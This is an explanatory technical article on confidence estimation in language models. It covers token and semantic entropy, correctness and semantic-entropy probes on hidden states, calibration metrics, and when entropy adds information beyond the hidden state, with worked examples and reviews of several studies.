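# Output entropy and hidden states as confidence signals in language models: when one is redundant given the other

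## What are output entropy, hidden states and calibration?

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. This procedure doesn't check whether the output is true, and a false answer can read as fluently as a true one. Users therefore want an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Producing such estimates is called uncertainty quantification. A system can use a good estimate to decide when to decline to answer, search for a source, or ask the user to clarify the question.

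The estimate can come from the model's outputs, using either the probabilities it assigns or how much its answers vary over several runs on the same question. It can also come from inside the model, using a small classifier trained on the intermediate numbers of the computation. Both kinds of estimate draw on the same computation, which is described below.

### From a question to a probability

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. An embedding table replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta). Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out the arithmetic that most current models share. Each block contains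 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token position at a time. Both add their results to the vector already there:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector h(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ. A model computes one hidden state for each layer at each token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 33 layers if the embeddings count as layer 0, a twelve-token prompt produces 33 × 12 = 396 hidden states, each with 4,096 entries. "The model's hidden state" is therefore ambiguous without a layer and a token position.

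Three steps lead from the last layer L to a prediction. A final normalisation rescales the hidden state. The unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies the rescaled vector and so gives every token a score, its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides them by their sum, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

z = W · norm(h(L)),  pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

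Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is" and only three next tokens have logits large enough to matter, with invented values of 5.0 for "Canberra", 4.3 for "Sydney" and 3.2 for "Melbourne". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a temperature. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it.

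### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

Output entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The invented distribution above has an entropy of 1.30 bits. A cruder score is the maximum softmax probability, max pᵢ, which is 0.60 here. Distributions with the same maximum can have different entropies. If "Canberra" kept its 0.60 while forty other tokens held 0.01 each, the entropy would rise to 3.10 bits.

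An answer usually runs to several tokens, and the common summary is the mean token entropy, the average over its T positions:

H_mean = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

Averaging entropy over all the tokens in an answer can hide uncertainty about the fact that matters. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last position decides whether the answer is right. If that position has an entropy of 1.30 bits and the five before it have 0.1 each, the mean is only 0.30. Entropy can also overstate uncertainty about the answer, because token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about what is true. At the start of an answer, a model may spread its probability over "The", "It's" and "Canberra" even when all three openings lead to the same city.

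Semantic entropy is an attempt to remove the second part. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that shared a meaning, and took the entropy over the groups. Two answers fall into one group when each entails the other, a judgement the researchers left to a second model. In symbols, the probability of a meaning C for a question x is the total probability of all the answers s that express it, and the entropy follows in the usual way:

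p(C | x) = Σ p(s | x) over all s in C

H_sem = −Σ p(C | x) log₂ p(C | x) over all meanings C

Nobody can enumerate every possible answer, so in practice the sum runs over a sample. The simplest version, the discrete one, takes the share of samples in each group as that group's probability. Say five samples come back as "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". These make two meanings, with shares of 3/5 and 2/5:

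H_sem = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97 bits

Counting each wording as a separate answer would have given log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the largest value that five samples allow. If all five had named Canberra, in whatever words, the semantic entropy would have been zero. The score can take only seven values, because five samples can form only seven combinations of group sizes. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues showed in 2026 that sampling also biases the score downward.

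The grouping step can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service, where some samples gave the day and others only the year. The clustering treated these as different meanings, so the method reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The researchers say their method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and is unsuited to errors the model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

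Token entropy and semantic entropy can also lead to opposite conclusions about a model's confidence on the same question. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a multiple-choice item to which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, and the right answer was B. The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, five draws from that distribution would almost never produce three other letters, so something besides the final letter must have varied between the runs. The study used only 20 to 50 questions per test, so it is more useful as an illustration of the two formulas than as evidence about small models in general.

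The scores differ in the computation and access they require. Token entropy requires no generation beyond a single answer, provided that the model's operator exposes the probabilities. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that semantic entropy multiplies the computation needed for generation by five to ten. The discrete version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers, so Farquhar and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4 when OpenAI did not release that model's probabilities.

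### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. The usual choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b),  where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The classifier is called a correctness probe when the property it predicts is whether the model's answer is right. To train one, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions with known answers, stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for each question, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits w and b to predict the marks. This does not change the language model. The researcher then measures how well the probe predicts on questions that were not used in the fitting.

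The choice of hidden state matters. Kossen and colleagues compared the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with the last token of the answer. Liang and colleagues read the final answer token at layer 17, which they chose by testing the layers on validation data. They drew 3,000 questions from each dataset, fewer than the 4,096 weights that a plain linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B would learn. With more weights than questions, a probe can fit its training data by chance. To reduce this risk, researchers commonly penalize large weights and first compress the hidden state into fewer dimensions (512 for Llama in this experiment, 128 for the two Qwen models).

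Output entropy needs no training, but a correctness probe must be trained on labels, which require a rule for deciding which answers are correct. Exact string matching would mark "$0.10" wrong when the reference answer is "10 cents". For their trivia questions, Liang and colleagues ignored capitalization, articles and punctuation when matching answers against a list of accepted names. When that failed, they asked a second model whether the answer and the reference entailed each other. Kossen and colleagues scored short answers by word overlap with the reference and had GPT-4 judge sentence-length ones. Each rule yields slightly different labels, and a probe learns the mistakes in its labels. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes need no reference answers because they are trained to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low, not whether an answer is correct.

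A probe's success shows that a simple classifier can extract the property from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses that property when it generates text.

### Ranking and calibration

One way a confidence score can be good is by scoring right answers higher than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. For entropy, one reverses the sign first, since high entropy means low confidence. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy over exact token sequences.

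AUROC depends on the order of the scores and on nothing else. Halving every score, or squaring it, leaves the AUROC untouched. Calibration concerns the values. A score is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

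ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Two further measures compare each prediction directly with what happened. Write p for the stated probability that an answer is right and c for the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − c)²

log-loss = −average of [c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log-loss. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. They penalize confident mistakes differently because the Brier score can't exceed 1, while log-loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log-loss of 4.6.

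A small example shows how much ranking and calibration can differ. A model answers ten questions, five correctly and five incorrectly. Score A gives every correct answer 0.96 and every incorrect one 0.92. Score B gives all ten answers 0.50. Score C gives the correct answers 0.95 and the incorrect ones 0.05. With ten equal bins for the calibration error, the results are as follows.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
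|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.96 / 0.92) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.424 | 1.28 |
| B (0.50 throughout) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| C (0.95 / 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly but gives even the wrong ones more than 90% confidence. Score B has no calibration error, but it can't be used to tell one answer from another. Score A can be converted to score C by changing its values without changing their order. Researchers can therefore often correct poor calibration afterwards with some labelled answers, but this kind of adjustment can't improve a ranking. ECE also depends on the bins. With twenty bins instead of ten, score A's two groups fall into separate bins and its ECE rises from 0.44 to 0.48, although no prediction has changed.

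Calibration is defined only for probabilities, so an entropy of 1.30 bits has to be converted into a probability before its calibration can be assessed. The maximum softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, but it is the probability of a token, and a model can put 0.99 on the first token of a false answer. Researchers have paid much less attention to calibration than to ranking. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that evaluate uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures.

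### Answering only above a threshold

Most practical uses of a confidence score are forms of selective prediction, in which the system answers if the confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person or a larger model. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and should raise accuracy on those that remain. Farquhar and colleagues measure this trade-off with a rejection accuracy curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining questions as the system refuses more of the low-confidence ones, and summarize it by the area under the curve.

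How much calibration matters depends on how the operator sets the threshold. An operator who wants to drop the worst half of the answers only needs a good ranking. Score A is enough for this, since a cut at 0.94 keeps the five right answers and discards the rest. But if the operator wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right and therefore sets the threshold at 0.90, the same score would lead them to accept all ten answers and be wrong half the time.

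An operator of a model with open weights could estimate whether an answer is correct using output entropy, a correctness probe on the hidden states, or both. The final hidden state determines the logits, which determine the probabilities and therefore the entropy, so a probe on that state already receives the information needed to compute the entropy. We cannot tell from this dependence alone whether entropy still carries incremental information, meaning that it improves the prediction of correctness beyond what the probe achieves alone.

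## Does the hidden state already determine the output entropy?

For a predictor that makes the best possible use of the final hidden state, output entropy adds nothing, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take one model and one token position. Let h be the hidden state after the last block, E the output entropy at that position, and T the correctness of the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The steps that lead from h to E involve no chance, and their weights stay the same from one question to the next. Equal states therefore give equal entropies, so there is a fixed function g with

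E = g(h)

Once a predictor knows that the state is some vector a, the further news that the entropy is g(a) rules nothing out. The chance that the answer is right stays where it was:

P(T = 1 | h, E) = P(T = 1 | h)

Information theory expresses the same fact through conditional mutual information, I(T; E | h), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about T that comes from learning E when h is already known. It equals H(E | h) − H(E | h, T). Both terms are zero, because h leaves no doubt about E:

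I(T; E | h) = 0

The proof does not assume that T is correctness, so the result holds even if T is the language of the answer or something unrelated to the answer. It also holds for any other score that a fixed formula computes from the same distribution, such as the maximum softmax probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or the entropy at a different temperature.

Knowing the hidden state makes the entropy redundant, but not the other way around. The chain rule for mutual information gives I(T; h) = I(T; E) + I(T; h | E), and the last term can't be negative. The hidden state h therefore carries at least as much information about correctness T as the entropy E does, and it may carry much more.

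### The chain from component updates to meanings

Liang and colleagues place this argument in a longer chain. They distinguish four things that an uncertainty score can be computed from, which they call lenses:

component updates → hidden state → token distribution → distribution over meanings

The first arrow adds up the updates at one position, and the second turns the resulting state into probabilities. The third groups answers by meaning, using some outside rule R. Their Lemma 3 states that each item in the chain is a function of the one before it. Any score computed from a later item could therefore, in principle, be computed from an earlier one. This rests on the Doob–Dynkin lemma, a standard result that one quantity is a function of another exactly when knowing the second is enough to answer every yes-or-no question about the first.

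By Corollary 4, the arrows can't be reversed, because each sends some different inputs to the same output. Many sets of updates have the same sum, and many wordings have the same meaning. The middle arrow matters most for entropy, and it loses surprisingly little. Normalisation discards the length of the hidden state, so doubling every entry of h leaves the prediction unchanged (one common variant, LayerNorm, also discards the average of the entries). The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities. Between these two steps, the unembedding matrix, which has far more rows than columns, turns the normalised state into logits. Researchers usually assume that this matrix has full rank, in which case different normalised states give different logits. Someone with the matrix and the complete list of token probabilities could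 then, in general, solve for the normalised state. Much more information is lost in the next step, when the entropy formula reduces the whole list to a single number.

Corollary 5 covers whether a given target can still be recovered after these losses. If the target is a function of a later item in the chain, it can be recovered from that item or any earlier one. If two hidden states lead to the same later item but have different values of the target, that item alone is not enough to recover it. Output entropy is a function of the token distribution, so it can be recovered from the final hidden state.

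Correctness fits this scheme less well, because the corollary assumes that the earlier item fixes the target. A model given the same prompt asking who the prime minister of Australia is will produce the same hidden state and the same answer every year, but an election can make that answer wrong. A hidden state can at best fix a probability of being correct. The equation P(T = 1 | h, E) = P(T = 1 | h) requires nothing stronger, so it is the safer statement of the argument. Liang and colleagues also describe semantic entropy as a readout of something sufficient for correctness at the level of meaning. Only the full distribution over meanings could be sufficient, because the entropy is also zero when an answer is consistently wrong.

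### What entropy leaves out

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how much the last reduction loses. Give "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), the entropy is

E = 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217 = 0.83 nats

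If the first two logits are swapped, "Sydney" has probability 0.665 and greedy decoding gives the wrong capital, but the entropy is still 0.83 nats because the sum contains the same three terms. All six orderings of the three logits give this entropy, and "Canberra" has the largest logit in only two of them. Entropy doesn't determine the largest probability either, since the distribution (0.691, 0.1545, 0.1545) also has an entropy of 0.83 nats.

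Entropy might still be a useful guide to correctness if models tended to be right when their distributions were sharp. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which even this statistical link disappears. For each question, the model produces one fixed right answer and one fixed wrong answer, each with probability 1/2. Both answers start with the same words, such as "The capital of Australia is". Where they first differ, two tokens have probability 1/2 each, so the entropy is ln 2, or 1 bit. At every other position the next token is certain and the entropy is zero. A sampled "Canberra" and a sampled "Sydney" therefore have the same entropies at every position. Half the answers with any given entropy score are right, so the mutual information between entropy and correctness is zero.

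The construction works for mean token entropy only if the right and wrong answers have equal length, a condition missing from the proof. If the right answer is longer, its mean token entropy is lower because the same single bit is averaged over more tokens.

To make the example more realistic, Srey and colleagues then blend the artificial model with an arbitrary one, such as a real language model, which receives weight λ. They conclude that entropy carries at most b(λ) + λ ln 2 nats of information about correctness, where b(λ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability λ. This bound goes to zero as λ does. The step does not seem to hold as written, because it assumes that answers from the artificial part still have identical entropies. Entropies computed from the blended model would usually differ slightly after "Canberra" and after "Sydney", and even a tiny difference can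 rank one answer above the other. The proposition itself still holds, because it claims only that some distribution makes entropy nearly uninformative, and the unblended case already proves that.

A second result of theirs connects information to ranking. If p is the share of right answers and S is any confidence score, then, under mild conditions,

|AUROC − 1/2| ≤ √( I(T; S) / (2p(1 − p)) )

When half the answers are right and the score carries 0.01 nats about correctness, the AUROC can't exceed 0.64.

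The determination argument does not guarantee that a probe on the hidden state can tell right answers from wrong ones, as the fifty-fifty model shows. Before the model draws "Canberra" or "Sydney", the preceding text is the same for both answers, so the hidden state is too, and no probe on that state could predict which one the model will draw. Once the model has processed its own answer, the states can differ, and a probe might tell the right answer from the wrong one. Whether it could depends on what the model represents at that point. The example specifies only output probabilities, and two models with identical output probabilities might represent different things.

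### How much survives in the logits

If the complete token distribution nearly determines the normalised state, a long enough list of logits should reveal almost as much as the state itself, and a short list should reveal little. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) tested something close to this on three vision-language models. The researchers showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a particular object. Many of the images were synthetic scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the scene, either from the hidden states that produced the first word of the reply or from the k highest final logits for that word. For k = 2 these are the logits of "yes" and "no". The table below gives the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first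 three columns show accuracy and the last shows an average error, where lower is better.

| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Shape | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10–13 logits) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| One logit per layer of the model (about 30–40) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
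| Fifteen logits per layer (about 500–600) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The researchers could recover the object's colour from about forty logits almost as well as from the hidden state, even though the reply was only "yes" or "no". The number of other objects in the scene was harder to recover, and even several hundred logits did not match the hidden state. With only the 20 highest logits for each reply, roughly the number that several commercial interfaces expose, accuracy on colour was between 0.37 and 0.48, still three to four times the baseline.

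When "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, the output entropy depends almost entirely on the gap between their two logits, so it can hardly carry more information than those logits do. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how well the two logits and the hidden state each predict the amount of noise added to an image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the prediction error was 0.78 with the two logits and 0.01 with the hidden state, compared with 1.00 for a baseline. The two-logit result is weaker than their claim that the noise level can be predicted with high accuracy even from the two logits.

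Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about confidence scores. The probes predicted properties of images, and the logits can retain information about an image without helping anyone judge whether the answer is right. The comparison also used the best hidden state from any layer, so part of the gap between the last two rows may come from information the model lost before its final layer rather than in the step to the logits.

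### Middle layers

Probes often read a middle layer, where the hidden state at the last position need not determine the output entropy. The prompts "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of France?" both end in a question mark. If they have the same number of tokens, the hidden state at that position is the same vector in both prompts at layer 0. The final distributions differ because attention heads in later layers bring in "Australia" or "France" from an earlier position. The layer 0 state therefore contains no information about the output entropy beyond what the question mark provides. In higher layers, the state contains more of what the output depends on, but some of it may still be missing until the last attention update.

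The difficulty is specific to reading one position at a time. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, gave an early version of the argument for networks in which each layer reads only the layer before it. Write x for the input, ŷ for the network's output and zᵢ for all the activations of layer i. They showed that

H(ŷ | zᵢ) = H(ŷ | x) for every layer i

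so a complete layer leaves exactly as much uncertainty about the output as the input does. They also showed that H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) and so on, which means that information about the input can only shrink with depth. A transformer obeys both rules if zᵢ stands for the hidden states at all positions up to the current one. A single position doesn't obey the second. The state at the question mark starts with no trace of Australia and gains one on the way up.

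The chain of Liang and colleagues also covers middle layers, but there the token distribution comes from passing the middle state directly through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, a technique known as the logit lens. The middle state determines that distribution, but the model draws its tokens from a different one, computed after the remaining layers have made their updates. The layer-17 state that they probe in their experiments therefore determines the entropy of the logit-lens distribution, but not necessarily the actual output entropy. If the state is compressed before a probe is fitted, even a final-layer state may no longer determine the logits.

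### Whole answers

The final-layer state at a position determines the distribution for the next token, so probes that read the last token of an answer are off by one position. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model predicts "Canberra" from the state at "is". The state at "Canberra" determines the entropy of the next token, perhaps a full stop. The entropy that matters most for the answer, at "is", therefore may not be recoverable from the state that the probe reads.

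Mean token entropy depends on still more states. For an answer of n tokens,

H_mean = (1/n) [g(h₁) + g(h₂) + … + g(hₙ)]

where h₁ is the final-layer state from which the model drew the first token, and so on. All n states together fix the mean. Liang and colleagues make room for this by distinguishing an atom, one observation at one layer and position, from a field, a set of such observations from the same pass. The field of final states fixes the field of token distributions and hence their mean entropy. One atom doesn't. The last state may contain traces of earlier uncertainty, since its attention heads can look back, but nothing in the architecture forces the model to keep them.

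Averaging the states before giving them to a probe does not solve the problem either, because g is not linear. For example, ignoring normalisation, suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens. One answer has logits (2, 0) at its first position and (−2, 0) at its second, with an entropy of 0.37 nats at each. Another has logits (0, 0) and an entropy of 0.69 nats at both positions. Both answers have average logits of (0, 0), and if their states differ only along the direction that produces these logits, their average states are also the same. Their mean entropies still differ by nearly a factor of two.

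The exact value of semantic entropy depends on the probability of every possible answer, including those the model never gave. Each answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, which the model computes from different states, after different opening words. Suppose a prompt asks for a country's capital in a full sentence, so that the first token is almost certainly "The". The final-layer state before that token need only predict "The". The model settles on the city several tokens later, using attention to retrieve the country's name from states that earlier layers stored for the prompt. Two prompts could therefore have the same final-layer state at their last position but quite different semantic entropies.

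Lemma 3 covers semantic entropy only given the final states at every position of every sampled answer, along with the answers themselves. The second arrow in the chain ends at a next-token distribution, but the third starts from the probabilities of whole sampled answers, which one next-token distribution does not supply. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in the wording of the lemma, where each map applies to its own collection of observations. With the full set of states and answers, the states yield the token probabilities, the products of these yield the answer probabilities, and the rule R sorts the answers into meanings. The lemma does not cover a probe on one vector from one pass, so a finding that semantic entropy improved such a probe would not contradict it. In practice semantic entropy also varies by chance, since two sets of five samples may fall into different groups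 while the hidden state at the end of the prompt stays the same.

### Other models and the question itself

The first model's hidden states do not determine the entropy of a second model's output, because the second model has its own weights and may have learned different facts. If the first model gives "Sydney" a high probability but the second model's output has high entropy, that entropy can make "Sydney" less likely to be correct, even given the first model's exact final state. A second pass through the same model with a changed prompt, such as a paraphrase of the question or a request to check the answer, can also add information, because it produces new states that the original final state at one position does not determine.

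Giving a predictor all the information that these signals depend on does not guarantee that it can compute them. With greedy decoding and fixed prompts, the text of the question determines the first model's answer, its entropy at every position, its exact semantic entropy and even the second model's entropy. If the dataset also fixes the reference answer, the text determines correctness too. All these signals are therefore redundant given the text, in the strict sense of the proof. But a small classifier given only the text "What is the capital of Australia?" could not compute any of them, because it would have to reproduce the computations of a model with billions of weights.

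The final hidden state is a much better starting point than the question for computing entropy, since the remaining steps are only a normalisation, one matrix multiplication, a softmax and a sum. But those steps involve exponentials over the entire vocabulary, while a logistic probe computes a single weighted sum. I(T; E | h) = 0 takes into account all the information in h, and a given class of probes may be able to extract only some of it. Adding entropy can therefore improve even a probe that reads the final hidden state, if the probe has not learned to compute entropy itself.

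## Can entropy be read from hidden states in practice?

Researchers have tested how well simple probes can predict a model's entropy from its hidden states. Most tests concern semantic entropy, which is harder to predict because no single hidden state determines it.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen and colleagues designed semantic entropy probes so that operators need not sample several answers to every question. Sampling is needed only beforehand, to produce training labels. For each training question, the researchers had the model write one answer by greedy decoding and stored the model's hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy.

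They used logistic regression, which needs a yes-or-no target, so they labelled each question's entropy as high or low. They placed the cut where it left the two groups as uniform as possible, by minimising

Σ_low (H − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H − mean_high)²

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9. Splitting them into equal halves puts 0.3 among the high values and gives a total squared error of 1.45. Splitting between 0.3 and 1.6 reduces the error to 0.11. In practice, equal halves worked almost as well. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which trains the same kind of probe, splits at the median.

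The experiments covered four question-answering datasets and five models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. When the models gave short answers and the probe read the last answer token, its AUROC for telling high from low semantic entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, generally rising towards the later layers. This does not mean the probe recovers the entropy's actual value.

The probes did only slightly worse when they used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. This is not very surprising for short answers, because the first token often begins the answer, so the next-token distribution already resembles the distribution over answers. But the probes also worked when Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B answered in full sentences, whose first word may reveal nothing about the answer. In this setting, an intermediate layer was more often the best. Kossen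 and colleagues suggest that states near the top layer mostly encode information about the next token, which in a sentence often depends mainly on grammar.

A probe can also score well just by recognising the type of question. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B was very high even in early layers. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy.

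To check for shortcuts of this kind, they gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. It also lowered the probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which clustered around 0.9 without the passage, even though none of the probe's training prompts included a passage. Since the questions were the same, their topic or form can't explain this drop, but the mere presence of a passage might. An irrelevant passage of similar length would have been a useful control.

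### Semantic entropy and correctness as training targets

Kossen and colleagues also compared their semantic entropy probes with correctness probes trained on the same number of questions. Semantic entropy was easier to predict from hidden states than correctness. They argue that this is because semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and noisy labels.

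The two probes also worked best at different layers in some models. For their summary results, the researchers joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, chosen for high performance. In Llama-2-7B these were layers 28 to 32 for semantic entropy and 18 to 22 for correctness. In Mistral-7B they were layers 28 to 32 and 12 to 16, respectively. Phi-3 Mini and Llama-2-70B did not show this pattern. Five joined states from a 7-billion-parameter model have 20,480 entries, and the probes had at most 2,000 training questions, so they depended heavily on the penalty for large weights.

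The researchers then used the correctness probe and the semantic entropy probe to predict whether answers were right. On questions from the dataset used in training, the two did about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness probe to 2.8 in favour of the semantic entropy probe. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the others, the semantic entropy probe did better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. It still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, so either the hidden states lacked some of the information that sampling provides or the probe failed to extract it.

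### Probes in other settings

The method can be used wherever there is a rule for deciding when two outputs mean the same thing. For code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups sampled programs by their behaviour using symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does for whole classes of inputs at once. It then trains linear and small neural-network probes on the resulting labels. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses a related target, the probability of the meaning that an answer expresses. In its two-dimensional plots, hidden states with similar values of this probability fell into distinct regions. Such plots can exaggerate the separation between groups, so they are weaker evidence than a probe's accuracy on new questions.

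Reading entropy from hidden states is more demanding when a model searches the web, because part of its uncertainty comes from outside the model. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-1.5B questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several sources. The model wrote a search query, read the results and answered. The researchers ran this process 20 times per question, grouped the answers by meaning and labelled each question by its semantic entropy. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on hidden states from blocks 7, 14 and 28. Both recovered the labels, and did so better from later blocks. The dataset's "easy", "medium" and "hard" labels poorly predicted how much the answers varied, so the probes probably did more than recognise difficult questions.

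If different queries return different pages, the hidden state in one run can't determine how the answers vary across runs. A probe can only learn which hidden states tend to occur with unstable answers.

Shi and colleagues mainly study what happens when one component of a system passes its output to another. An uncertain decision can arrive as a clean query or answer, and the next component then relies on it too much, a problem they call "confidence laundering". Suppose a model chooses among three search queries. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.23 nats, and with 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 it is 1.10 nats, but the model sends the same query in both cases. In their tests, a downstream predictor identified uncertain cases better with a signal derived from the hidden states than with the answer alone, or with the answer plus a numerical score or a verbal description of the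 uncertainty. This comparison somewhat favours hidden states, because a single score or a short description can hold far less information, regardless of what it measures or describes.

### Entropy at the current and next token

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for token-level entropy in Llama-3.1-70B. They took hidden states at layer 21 of 80, where the state at one position need not yet determine the output entropy, and sorted them by several quantities:

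- the entropy of the token the model was about to predict;
- the entropy of the prediction one position later;
- the entropy of the distribution for the token it had just read;
- the surprise of that token, −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it;
- running averages of entropy and surprise over past and future positions.

For each quantity, they divided the states into 20 or 40 bins from low to high and averaged the states in each bin. Each time, the averages formed a curve that followed the order of the bins. Layer 21 therefore already contains some information about how uncertain the model has just been and is about to be.

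The entropy of the later prediction depends on which token comes next. Under sampling, the model has not yet drawn that token, so the current state can contain at most an expectation of the later entropy. If entropies at neighbouring positions are correlated, a state that represents only the current entropy would also produce an ordered curve for the next one. Because the curves show averages, individual states could lie far from them, and the curves do not show how accurately a probe could read the entropy from one state.

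The directions of these curves depended on what the model was reading. The instruction-tuned model's curves for web text mostly pointed the same way as those of the base model, the version before instruction tuning, but its curves for its own replies pointed in quite different directions. The directions differed almost as much when the researchers kept the chat format but replaced the model's replies with another model's. A linear probe for entropy fitted on ordinary text might therefore fail on the model's own answers, which are what a confidence estimator has to judge. The median entropy also differed, at 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 on web text.

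### Neurons that regulate entropy

Probes do not show how a model sets its entropy, but *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies part of the mechanism. A neuron here is one unit in the middle layer of a feed-forward network. When active, it adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. In the last block, this typically raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. But GPT-2 Small has a few neurons with unusually large output vectors that barely affect the logits directly. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons.

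These neurons exploit a gap in the unembedding matrix. The hidden state of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the matrix shrinks about a dozen directions in this space almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions. Write the final hidden state as v + u, where u is the part that the matrix nearly ignores. The logits are then roughly

z ≈ W · v / size(v + u)

because the final normalisation divides the whole state by its size. A larger u leaves v unchanged but increases the divisor, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Softmax then gives a flatter distribution with the same token on top, just as a higher temperature would.

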